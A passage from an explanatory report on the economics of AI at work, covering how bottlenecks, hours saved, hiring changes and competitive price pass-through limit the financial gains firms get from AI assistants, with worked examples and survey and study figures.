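The time-share formula assumes that someone who finishes drafting early can get on with the rest of the job, but in many firms someone else does the rest. Suppose five analysts draft 25 reports a week, and a partner who has 25 hours a week for reviews spends an hour on each one. If a tool makes the analysts 25% faster, they send the partner about 31 drafts a week. The partner's review is a bottleneck because the partner still has time for only 25, so about six drafts pile up every week and the firm sells no more reports than before.

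Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993 models such production chains. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the qualities of the tasks together. If a product needs ten tasks and each goes right 95% of the time, the product comes out right about 60% of the time. A machine that did one of the ten perfectly would raise that to only 63%. Charles Jones has applied similar reasoning about "weak links" to poor countries and, more recently, to AI. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb use the O-ring model to study automation inside a job. In their version, a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time to do the remaining tasks well, so those tasks become more valuable.

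Most real cases lie somewhere between the partner's queue and a worker who can move freely from task to task. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe them with a constant-elasticity production function, a standard formula for combining two inputs. One input is the output of an earlier stage, such as drafts. The other is human effort at the next stage, such as review. If the earlier stage produces A times as much while effort at the next stage stays the same, final output rises by a factor of

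[w × A^ρ + (1 − w)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight w measures how much the earlier stage matters. Initially, 1% more output from that stage raises final output by w%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is zero, extra drafts are useless without extra review, as in the partner's case. When σ is above 1, the firm could mostly make do with drafts alone.

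With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, w = 0.5 and ρ = −3. If AI doubles the output of the first stage, the bracket is 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and final output rises by 21%. As AI speeds up the first stage without limit, the first term approaches zero and the gain in final output approaches 26%, the most the firm can gain from that stage.

| Output of the AI-assisted stage | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
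|---|---|---|---|
| 25% more | 9.8% | 11% | 12% |
| Twice as much | 21% | 33% | 41% |
| Ten times as much | 26% | 82% | 216% |
| Unlimited | 26% | 100% | no limit |

For a 25% speed-up, the elasticity hardly matters: the result is 10% to 12% in every column. For a tenfold speed-up, the result depends almost entirely on the elasticity. An employer can therefore ignore it when buying an ordinary writing assistant, but not when buying agents that produce code many times faster.

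In the middle column, the formula reduces to 1 ÷ (1 − w + w/A), which is the time-share formula with w in place of s. Demirer and colleagues point out that the unlimited case, 1 ÷ (1 − s), is also the ceiling Jones (2026) derives for an economy that fully automates tasks making up a share s of its spending.

The 26% ceiling holds only if nobody changes what they do. Demirer and colleagues hold effort at later stages fixed to keep the algebra manageable, which they call a significant simplification. When one person does both halves of a job and can shift hours between them, doubling the speed of one half raises output by a third, even if more of one half can't make up for less of the other. So the tool can be worth much more to a firm that moves some drafters to reviewing, if they can review well enough.

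### From lines of code to released software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because programmers' tools record every stage. A developer writes lines of code in files, then saves related changes as a "commit". One or more commits go into a pull request. Pull requests add up to a project, and the project's owners occasionally publish a numbered version, or release, for people to use.

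Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, through three generations of AI tools. The first was autocomplete, the only feature GitHub Copilot offered in 2022. The second was interactive agents such as Claude Code, which edit files while the developer watches. The third was autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex when it runs remotely, which work on a task on their own and submit a finished pull request.

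The tools were not assigned at random, so they built a comparison group by matching. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with one who never adopted it, had written code at a similar pace over the previous 12 weeks, and had opened a pull request on the matching date one year earlier. They required a pull request on that date because people tend to try new tools when they are busy, and a busy spell would otherwise look like an effect of the tool. They went back a year because many developers use AI without leaving a public trace, and a comparison group from the same months would have included some of them. Before adoption, the two groups' output moved in parallel.

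The table gives the rise in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, compared with the developer's output before adoption. The totals are sums of the unrounded figures for the three generations.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
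| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none | 30% |

Commits increase by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when interactive agents are added, and 180% when autonomous agents are added too. The total increase is only about 50% for projects and 30% for releases. There is no figure for the effect of autonomous agents on releases because they cannot publish releases.

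Part of the long-run gain in commits may come from a busy spell that the matching missed. To estimate how large that part could be, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on Docker, a popular programming tool that does not use AI. Developers who adopted Docker made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if Docker caused none of that increase, a busy spell with the same effect would explain only about a fifth of the 109% gain for interactive agents.

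The percentages are hard to apply to a payroll, though, because they average individual gains, counting a hobbyist as much as a full-time engineer. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. A company's full-time engineers are probably more like the most active quarter, who averaged about 21 commits a week.

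The rise in releases also came largely from one tool. Developers who adopted Claude Code published 29% more releases, while those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or Codex published about 1% and 0% more. This comparison can't show whether Claude Code is better at the later stages or the people who chose it are. The estimates for the other two tools are imprecise, and for GitHub's agent the data fit anything from a 15% fall to a 17% rise.

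Counting releases can understate what an employer gets, just as counting lines of code overstates it. A version with ten new features counts the same as a version with one, so a team that publishes every month and now puts twice as much into each version would show no gain.

To estimate the elasticity, Demirer and colleagues started with the 228% rise in lines of code from autocomplete and applied their formula five times, once for each later stage. They used autocomplete because it only helps people write code, so any gain at a later stage must have come through the stages before it. The best fit was a weight of 0.75 on the earlier stage and an elasticity of 0.25. With those values, the 228% rise in code raises releases by about 9%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise them by about the same.

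That low elasticity depends heavily on the first drop, from 228% for lines to 51% for files. If AI merely makes code wordier, the 228% is too high and the elasticity too low. Demirer and colleagues reply that developers accept or reject each autocomplete suggestion, and that wordiness cannot inflate counts of pull requests or releases. They also call their production function highly stylized and the result suggestive, which seems right for two parameters fitted to five data points.

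*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, also found a small gain. It used a classifier to identify AI-written functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) in more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that developers' quarterly output rose by 3.6% as a result. If writing functions were the whole job and AI did its share instantly, the time-share formula would give a 41% gain in output.

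### New apps and their users

Demirer and colleagues also counted new software released on four marketplaces. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. New apps on Google Play, the store for Android phones, fell for years to a low of about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000 by mid-2026. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

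People did not use more new software. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals stayed flat or fell. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The extra apps may be worse, or people may lack the time to find and try them, a question that can't be settled with these data. Either way, the last bottleneck may be the firm's customers.

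The marketplaces and the public projects on GitHub leave out most of what employers pay programmers to write, which is internal software and products for other businesses. A company that builds a payroll system for its own use doesn't need to attract outside users. Demirer and colleagues had no good measure of software quality, and they warn that their numbers may not carry over to other occupations, because AI use has advanced furthest in software.

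### Whether better tools remove the bottleneck

If people hold up the later stages, AI that can do those stages would let more of the gain reach finished work. The GitHub data give this some support. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, and its effect on pull requests was a third of its effect on commits. Autonomous agents write whole pull requests, and their effect on pull requests was twice their effect on commits. Demirer and colleagues also took the formula they had fitted to autocomplete and used it to predict the effect of interactive agents. The predictions for files, commits and pull requests were about two thirds too low. They conclude that interactive agents help directly with the middle of the chain, and that the bottleneck is moving towards the end of it.

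In their model, a tool's effect on releases depends heavily on which stage of the work it helps with. With the fitted values, a tool that raised pull requests by just 20% would lead to about 9% more releases, the same increase as a tool that produced unlimited code. By this estimate, an employer should care more about whether an assistant can take over testing, checking and approval than about how fast it drafts.

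The tools also improved during the study. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits held steady through the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.5 model in November. Copilot's autocomplete, whose model did not change during the months studied, showed no such rise. The data end in March 2026, so they exclude the effects of later models.

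Even so, the best of these tools raised releases far less than commits. Review time grows in proportion to the amount of AI work, unless reviewers can safely check less of it. The ceiling disappears only when AI does a stage well enough that nobody has to check it, and then the same question arises for the next stage. Employers may want a person to stay in charge of some stages, however capable the tool is. At a law firm, for example, a partner signs the opinion and is responsible if it is wrong.

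### Hours saved across whole jobs

An employer who doesn't know s, k or the elasticity can instead ask workers how much time AI saves them over a whole week. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming do this in a nationally representative online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. They ask people who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Respondents choose a bracket from "less than one hour" to "more than four", and everyone who did not use AI counts as zero.

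The latest figures in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* show that 40.5% of employed adults used generative AI for work in August 2026. They spent 5.3% of all work hours using it, and it saved 2.1% of all work hours. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports slightly higher figures for May, with 45.2% of workers using it, 6.3% of hours spent on it and 2.2% of hours saved. Summer may explain the drop, since the saving also fell slightly in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Overall, that series shows the saving growing from 1.4% of hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

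The time-share formula shows that a 2.1% saving is consistent with experiments in which AI made people 15% or 50% faster. For every 100 hours worked in August, workers used AI in 5.3 and saved 2.1. Without AI, the work done in those 5.3 hours would have taken 7.4, so workers were about 40% faster while using AI, which is within the experimental range. But they used it for only 7% of their work. With s = 0.07 and k = 1.4, the formula gives a gain of about 2% for the whole economy.

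At the example firm, 2.1% of payroll is about $210,000 a year, less than a tenth of the $2.5 million in the simple estimate. An office would save more than the average, which includes cooks and nurses. Poleg's chart of the survey's results by industry, in *Old/New*, shows that reported savings rise with the amount of information handling in the work. In business and financial occupations, reported savings were 3.2% of hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.5% a year earlier, according to FRED. That would be worth about $320,000 a year to the example firm.

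*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes AI use as "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do. Measures of what AI could do explain only part of the differences in use between occupations, and use varies a good deal even among people doing very similar work. Chatterji and colleagues likewise found that messages at companies paying for ChatGPT Enterprise were spread over many kinds of task rather than concentrated in one workflow. Saving a few minutes at many points in the day leaves most bottlenecks in place.

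All these savings are workers' own estimates, as FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* cautions, and METR's trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. They also differ widely between surveys. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used AI for work in the past week. If the 2.2% saving is divided among them, each saved about 5.5% of their hours on average, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. The LSE survey found 7.5 hours. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) supports the lower figure, as 25% of workers who had used AI in the previous week said it saved them less than an hour and 31% said one to two hours.

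The bracketed question puts someone who saved five hours in the same "more than four hours" group as someone who saved twenty. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026. More than half of the workers did not use AI regularly, but 9% of workers said it saved them eight hours a week or more, and they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. The tracker's total could therefore be too low, or a few enthusiasts could be overestimating their savings. For an employer, the average matters less than whether its own staff include people who save this much time.

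Lazer and colleagues also found that savings rise steeply with education, income and seniority. This can be true even though novices gained most in the experiments. AI speeds up novices more on a given task, so their k is higher, but well-paid people may spend more of the week on writing and analysis that AI can help with, so their s is higher. If the difference in s outweighs the difference in k, multiplying the average speed-up by total pay gives too low a figure.

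Few managers have noticed a gain. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. A 2% saving is easy to miss in a company's accounts because sales can change by more than that for other reasons, and some of the saved time may not have produced extra output. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, which would be worth about $140,000 a year to the example firm.

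## What happens to the hours saved

A salaried worker costs the same whether AI saves her three hours a week or none. Apart from the added bill for the software, her employer's accounts change only if the firm uses the time to sell more work, manage with fewer people or paid hours, or avoid a cost such as a freelancer's invoice or a refund to an unhappy client.

At the example firm, a tool that makes drafting 25% faster saves 8% of all hours, or 3.2 hours in a 40-hour week. If the 100 workers are each paid for 2,000 hours a year, they save 16,000 hours a year in total. At the firm's cost of $50 an hour, that time is worth $800,000, but payroll stays at $10 million.

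| Use of the saved hours | What would change in the firm's records |
|---|---|
| More of the same work | Jobs finished and sales rise while payroll stays flat |
| Better work | Corrections, complaints and refunds fall; repeat business may rise later |
| New tasks, such as checking AI output | Timesheets list different activities; sales and payroll stay the same |
| Shorter days | Staff use company systems less in the evening; payroll falls only for those paid by the hour |
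| Longer days | Staff use company systems more; sales per employee may rise even if sales per hour do not |
| Slack that nobody reports | Nothing |
| Smaller teams | Payroll falls, at once after layoffs or slowly as posts stay empty |

Using the saved hours for more of the same work brings in money soonest, if customers want it and no bottleneck holds it up. Replacing outside help is even simpler. If the example firm pays freelancers $200,000 a year for overflow drafting and its own staff can now do that work, it saves that $200,000.

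The financial gain from better work is harder to trace. A client who stays for another year rarely says that better memos were the reason, and by then the firm may have changed its prices and replaced half its team. Time spent checking AI output may bring in no money, although it can prevent an expensive mistake. In a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, most chatbot users said they moved saved time to other tasks, which could fall under almost any row of the table.

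### Less email, the same meetings

The best evidence on where the time goes in ordinary offices comes from an experiment Microsoft ran with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers. Half were chosen by lottery to get Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside the programs they already used for email, video meetings and documents. For six months, Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent on each activity, but not the content of their work.

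Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. For workers who used Copilot regularly (in at least half of the weeks) because the lottery gave them access, the estimated cut was 3.6 hours, or 31%. They did the same work in less time, replying to about as many email conversations as before.

Little else changed. People used Copilot most often in video meetings, but they spent as much time in meetings as before. They also spent about as much time in Word and finished about as many documents. Regular users did finish co-written documents in about nine days instead of the usual twelve. The number of co-written documents rose slightly, by about one extra per worker every year and a half.

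Dillon and colleagues considered two reasons why workers saved time on email but not on meetings and documents. The first is that people may do more of a task when it takes less effort, and the extra work can cancel the saving. The second is that people can change how they handle their own inbox, but they need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting or take over a document. The researchers favour the second, partly because the mix of meetings people attended barely changed. However, workers with more Copilot users around them did not change their meetings either. Even in that group, only 37% of close colleagues had the tool on average, which may have been too few to change a team's habits.

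Workers saved 1.3 hours a week on email, but 0.3 of those hours, nearly a quarter, fell outside normal working hours and went to their evenings and weekends. At the example firm, the full 1.3 hours would be worth about $320,000 a year at cost, and the hour saved during normal working hours about $250,000.

Staff with Copilot also gained 1.4 hours a week of what the researchers call concentration time, meaning blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email. The software could not show whether they spent those blocks planning a project, phoning a client or reading the news. With no clear rise in finished documents, an employer would have had trouble finding even the $250,000 in its sales.

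Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though the finding that meetings did not change does not favor the product. The tool was also new and weaker than today's assistants. The differences between employers may matter more to a firm buying an assistant now. People with Copilot used it in 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest. A person's employer predicted their use better than their industry or earlier work habits did. Dillon and colleagues suggest that training or management may explain this, but they could not observe either.

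### Longer days

In other jobs, the day may have grown longer. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, studied 124,385 people in the American Time Use Survey between 2004 and 2023, each of whom accounted for a single day in 15-minute steps. They left out the technology sector to study people who use AI rather than those who build it.

To measure AI exposure, the researchers selected about 9,000 of the most heavily cited AI patents and used one of OpenAI's GPT models to score how closely each patent matched the tasks of each occupation. An occupation's exposure in a given year is the sum of its scores for patents from the previous five years. Management analysts ranked near the top in 2023, and barbers, dancers and meat packers near the bottom.

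People in an occupation at the 75th percentile of this ranking worked 2.25 hours a week more than similar people in an occupation at the 25th. The difference fell to 1.15 hours when the researchers controlled for permanent differences between occupations, so that the estimate relied on changes in exposure over time. Leisure fell as exposure rose, and most of the lost time came from relaxing, socialising and travelling rather than screen time.

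They also ran a difference-in-differences test around ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using a separate measure of exposure to generative AI. Between 2022 and 2023, the same step up the ranking was associated with 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week.

Jiang and colleagues offer three explanations, and tested each.

- AI makes an hour of work more productive, so both employer and worker have reason to want more hours. Working time rose more with exposure to AI that helps people do their tasks than with exposure to AI in general, and hourly wages rose with it.
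- AI makes it easier to monitor staff. When offices closed in 2020, hours rose more in remote-capable occupations that were more exposed to AI monitoring tools, by 2.2 hours a week for the same step up the ranking. The researchers found no such rise among self-employed people, who have no boss to watch them.
- Workers often lack the bargaining power to take the gain as time off. Hours rose less where employers had to compete harder for staff.

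They also consider it unlikely that people were working longer to cover the tasks of dismissed colleagues, because exposure had no clear link with employment in those years.

The ChatGPT result is too large to take at face value. An extra 3.75 hours is almost 11% of the average working week in the diaries, yet even in August 2026 American workers spent only 5.3% of their hours using generative AI. Other changes that affected desk jobs more than manual ones in 2023, such as calls to return to the office, could explain part of the increase. The estimate for the whole period depends less on the events of a single year, but much of the AI it covers is old. The influential patents include auto-completion, touch-screen gestures and a doorbell system, which provide little evidence about the effects of an assistant that drafts reports.

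If the smaller estimate of 1.15 hours did apply to the example firm, its salaried staff would work 2.9% more for the same pay, worth $290,000 a year at cost. The extra output would come from longer hours, but it could easily look like a productivity gain. The Copilot trials with software developers counted pull requests per week, so output from any extra evening work would be included in the tool's measured effect.

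Longer days also have a downside. Jiang and colleagues found that people in more exposed occupations rated their employers slightly lower on Glassdoor, a website for reviewing workplaces. Moves to larger firms or more senior jobs were also about 3.7% more common. The Copilot experiment is evidence against longer days, since Copilot cut evening email. Because the experiment used a lottery, it is stronger evidence of cause, but it tracked a few programs over six months, while the diaries cover everything people did in a day.

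### Time that workers keep to themselves

Salaried workers have a reason not to mention saved time. An analyst who says the monthly report now takes one day instead of two may get a second report to write for the same pay, so it is safer to hand in the first one on the usual date.

The evidence on how often workers hide the hours they save is poor. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* cites a news report that nearly half of US employees use AI tools their employers have banned. That figure is second-hand, and it doesn't show whether those employees hide any hours. Someone who pastes a contract into a banned chatbot may use the time saved to finish two more contracts.

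Surveys of workers also find much more AI use than surveys of firms. Dillon and colleagues take this as a sign that people start using the tools before their employers have a plan for them. But part of the gap comes from how the surveys word their questions. Tabarrok (2026) explains in *AI and Employment* that the Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI to produce goods and services, and about 10% said yes by late 2025. The figure jumped to about 18% because the bureau broadened the question to cover AI in any business function.

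*Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that surveys have documented both quiet resistance and sabotage. Workers who avoid or undermine a tool save less time with it, so they have less saved time to hide.

In the Hensher equation for business travel, the employer loses the share r of saved time that employees keep as leisure. None of these figures gives a usable value of r for AI. A firm can get a rough idea of its own r by giving out licences by lottery and asking staff anonymously how much time they save. Suppose staff with licences report saving three hours a week but finish no more work than colleagues without them. The hours have then gone into quality, checking or slack, or were never saved, and someone has to look at the work itself to find out which.

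### Smaller teams, mostly through less hiring

Saved hours show up most clearly in a firm's accounts when it cuts staff, but it can rarely cut as many people as the percentage implies. A saving of 8% frees one full post for every 12.5 people, and only if they can do one another's work. The 2.1% saving that American workers reported in August 2026 frees one post for every 48. For a marketing team of five, an 8% saving frees 0.4 of a post and a 2.1% saving frees about 0.1.

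The firm may also save less on pay if the jobs it cuts are junior ones. Suppose eight juniors leave the example firm and are not replaced, and everyone else, including senior staff, uses their saved hours to do the juniors' work. Eight average workers cost $800,000, but juniors cost $60,000 each, so payroll falls by only $480,000.

The staffing data look worst for young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young people's employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept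 pace with the less exposed ones. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable employment gap among experienced workers and no sign of mass job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap among young workers arose mainly because firms hired fewer of them, rather than because more of them left. Firms did not adjust base pay in the same way. In a single firm's accounts, the reduced hiring would appear only as a wage bill that grew a little more slowly than planned.

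The three researchers warn that these are descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. However, the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do the task for them rather than help them with it.

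Rising interest rates are the main alternative explanation to AI. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, describes research showing that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, as interest rates rose and before ChatGPT was released. This makes it hard to blame AI for the start of the decline. Interest rates explain less well why the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after they had peaked.

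Even if AI is the reason firms are hiring fewer people, it may not yet have saved the hours those people would have worked. The St. Louis Fed notes that some companies have laid off large numbers of people because they expected much higher productivity, with mixed results. A firm that stops hiring juniors because it expects such gains saves their pay immediately, but if the gains don't come, the remaining staff work longer or the work goes undone.

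Few firms report laying people off because of AI. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports an August survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey, where 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers used AI. Among the service firms that used it, 4% had laid people off because of it in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier. No manufacturer reported layoffs. About 15% of the service firms using AI had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and 13% had hired more.

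Retraining was far more common, at just over a third of these service firms and more than a fifth of manufacturers using AI. Most of it taught people to do their existing jobs with AI, and many companies stressed how to check its output. Training also takes paid hours, which offset some of the time saved in the first year. At the median service firm with AI, only 17% of workers used it, so few teams save enough hours to cut a job.

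Tabarrok reports that in a national Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. More recent news is somewhat worse. Ehsan (2026) reports in *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* that the Federal Reserve's October 2026 field report found AI starting to eliminate jobs in five of its 12 districts.

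Surveys like these count firms, so a layoff of three people weighs as much as one of 3,000. They also rely on companies' own accounts. Brookings warns that a chief executive can take more pride in blaming AI for a hiring freeze than in admitting to overhiring after the pandemic. Some of the 15% who say AI reduced their hiring may be blaming it for this reason.

### What executives see

Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect of AI on productivity. The survey defined productivity as sales per employee, which rises if the firm sells more or employs fewer people. It does not change if staff spend the hours they save writing better memos, checking one another's AI drafts or working less. Workers can therefore be right that AI saves them time even if productivity, measured this way, has not changed.

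Over the next three years, the same executives expect AI to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. These add up to slightly more than the 1.4% productivity gain they predict, so they expect to use about half of the gain to produce more and half to reduce staff. At the example firm, 0.7% of employment is less than one job. Employees in the United States, asked the same question, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

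Executives at large firms expected deeper cuts than those at small firms. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in another survey. Executives at larger companies expected AI to shrink their workforce, while those at smaller ones expected modest growth. This makes sense because a company with 300 people in its claims department can combine scattered minutes into whole jobs more easily than one with six. The paper also found that routine clerical roles were declining and relative demand for skilled technical roles was rising, so some of the payroll that firms save on clerks will go to higher-paid technical staff.

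Orrell (2026), in *The Daily Scrape*, a newsletter on AI and work, reports that executives in a revised version of the Yotzov survey credit AI with adding 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the previous three years, slightly more than in the earlier version. They expect it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. At the example firm, three years at 0.2 points would be worth about $60,000 a year, compared with the $800,000 of hours that a faster drafting tool could save. Orrell also describes an analysis of the S&P 500 by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, which found that revenue per worker rose at the seven largest technology companies and stayed flat at the other 493.

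## What an extra hour is worth to the employer, and what customers receive

A faster drafting tool saves the example firm 16,000 hours a year. The salary-based estimate values those hours at their cost of $50 each, or $800,000. But a firm that keeps its staff earns whatever the extra work sells for, which may be several times what it costs to produce, or nothing. Rivals with the same tool may then cut their prices, and clients may ask for a share of the saving.

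### When an hour is worth more than its pay

If clients are waiting, an extra hour can be worth twice its pay. Suppose the example firm charges $120 for an hour of work, and $20 of that covers costs that rise with output, such as sales commission. Each extra hour then adds $100 after those costs, so the 16,000 hours are worth $1.6 million.

An employer that earns $100 from an hour costing $50 should already have hired more people, so something must have stopped it. Recruiting and training can take months, and a rush of orders may end before a new hire becomes productive. The hour is worth this much more than it costs only while the staff shortage lasts. If a firm has had a waiting list for years, the cause may be a bottleneck such as a partner's review time, in which case faster drafting will not shorten the list.

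Law firms charge far more for an hour than they pay for it. HRD's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay*, which draws on a Financial Times report, gives an average rate of $798 an hour for associates (salaried lawyers below partner) at the largest US firms in 2026. An associate who costs the firm $400,000 a year and bills 1,800 hours costs about $222 per billed hour. If AI frees an hour and the firm sells it to another client at the full rate, the firm earns 3.6 times what it pays for that hour. The $798 normally also covers rent and support staff, but one more hour from the same associate adds little to either expense.

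Monopsony power can make an hour worth more than its pay even without a waiting list. Suppose the example firm would have to raise everyone's pay by $250 a year to attract a 101st worker. The new worker's pay would be $100,250 and the raises for the other 100 would total $25,000, so the hire would cost $125,250. The firm stops hiring when another worker would bring in less than that, although it pays each worker only $100,000. A tool that frees the same hours requires no raises, so each hour is worth about $62.50. The 16,000 hours are worth about $1 million.

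If an employer must raise pay by 1% to attract e% more workers, the marginal revenue product of an hour is pay × (1 + 1/e). Here e is 4, so an hour is worth 25% more to the employer than its pay. The Sling's *Microsoft Says AI Has Boosted Worker Productivity. Their Pay Doesn't Reflect It* suggests that employers' power over pay explains why developers have seen little of the gain from AI.

### When an hour is worth less

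Some firms cannot sell more work at any reasonable price. For example, an insurer might employ ten people to process all its claims, at a total cost of $1 million a year. A tool that saves 8% of their hours frees 1,600 hours, which cost the insurer $80,000. But processing claims faster does not create more claims to process, so the freed hours are worth nothing to the insurer unless it can stop paying for them.

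Most firms can sell more, but at a lower price. If all the example firm's work becomes 25% faster, its usual 200,000 hours cover work that used to take 250,000. The firm then needs buyers for another 50,000 hours of work, measured at the old speed. Suppose the best new client brings in $50 per hour of this extra work, after other costs, and the amount falls steadily to $20 for the last hour. The average is $35, so the firm gains $1.75 million instead of the $2.5 million in the simple estimate.

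The firm would do better to turn away any of those clients who pay less than $40 for work that used to take an hour, because that work now costs it $40 in pay. It then earns $750,000 by selling extra work that would have taken about 16,700 hours at the old speed, and saves $1.33 million by cutting about 26,700 paid hours. The total is $2.08 million, slightly more than the $2.0 million it would get by selling nothing extra and cutting hours until output returned to its old level.

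An hour's value is hardest to judge in a cost centre, a department such as human resources or compliance whose work the company uses but does not sell. If a faster human resources team writes more internal memos, the company earns nothing from them. The time saved has financial value only if it replaces something the company would otherwise pay for.

An extra hour can be worth a lot to the employer. Suppose a company has a ten-person legal department whose staff cost $50 an hour on average, and a tool saves them 1,600 hours, which cost $80,000. If they spend 100 of those hours on work the company used to send to outside associates at $798 an hour, they save it $79,800. *Law firms' billing model faces disruption* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that corporate clients increasingly use their own lawyers and AI for legal work. The same hour would be worth almost nothing if the department had no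 outside bills to cut.

### How much of a saving reaches customers

Price pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches customers as lower prices. Once a firm knows what its saving is worth, the part it keeps is

saving × (1 − pass-through) + profit on added sales

Suppose the example firm's clients pay it $12 million a year, and the tool cuts its payroll from $10 million to $8 million for the same work. The firm keeps $1.5 million of the $2 million saving if pass-through is 25%, and $400,000 if it is 80%. Lower prices may also bring in new work, which would add to either figure.

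How much of the saving customers receive depends mainly on whether rival firms have the tool as well. If only one firm has it, its rivals' costs and the prices they need to charge stay the same. That firm can match their prices and keep the saving, or charge slightly less and take some of their clients. If every firm has the tool, any firm that keeps its old price risks losing clients to one that charges less.

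A standard model named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot puts numbers on this. Several firms sell the same service, each decides how much to sell, and the price falls in a straight line as total sales rise. With N firms, the price settles at

(a + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) ÷ (N + 1)

where a is the most that any customer would pay and each c is one firm's cost per unit. If one firm's cost falls by $1, the price falls by 1/(N + 1) of a dollar. If every firm's cost falls by $1, the price falls by N/(N + 1).

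| Firms in the market | Pass-through if one firm has the tool | Pass-through if all have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% |

The more competitors there are, the more a firm gains from being the only one with the tool, and the less it keeps once they all have it. AI assistants are on sale to everyone, so a firm is unlikely to be the only one with the tool for long. But real markets adjust more slowly than in the model. Clients who trust their lawyer or auditor may not switch to save a few per cent, and they often cannot tell whether a cheaper firm does equally good work.

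How much lower prices increase sales depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With a pass-through of 50%, the example firm's clients pay $1 million less for the same work, a price cut of 8.3%. If the elasticity is 2, they buy 16.7% more work. The original amount of work now sells for $11 million and costs $8 million in pay, so the extra work adds 16.7% of the $3 million difference, or $500,000. Together with the $1 million in savings that it doesn't pass on, the firm gains $1.5 million. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

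| Elasticity of demand | Firm keeps, 50% pass-through | Firm keeps, 80% pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clients buy no more) | $1.0 million | $0.4 million |
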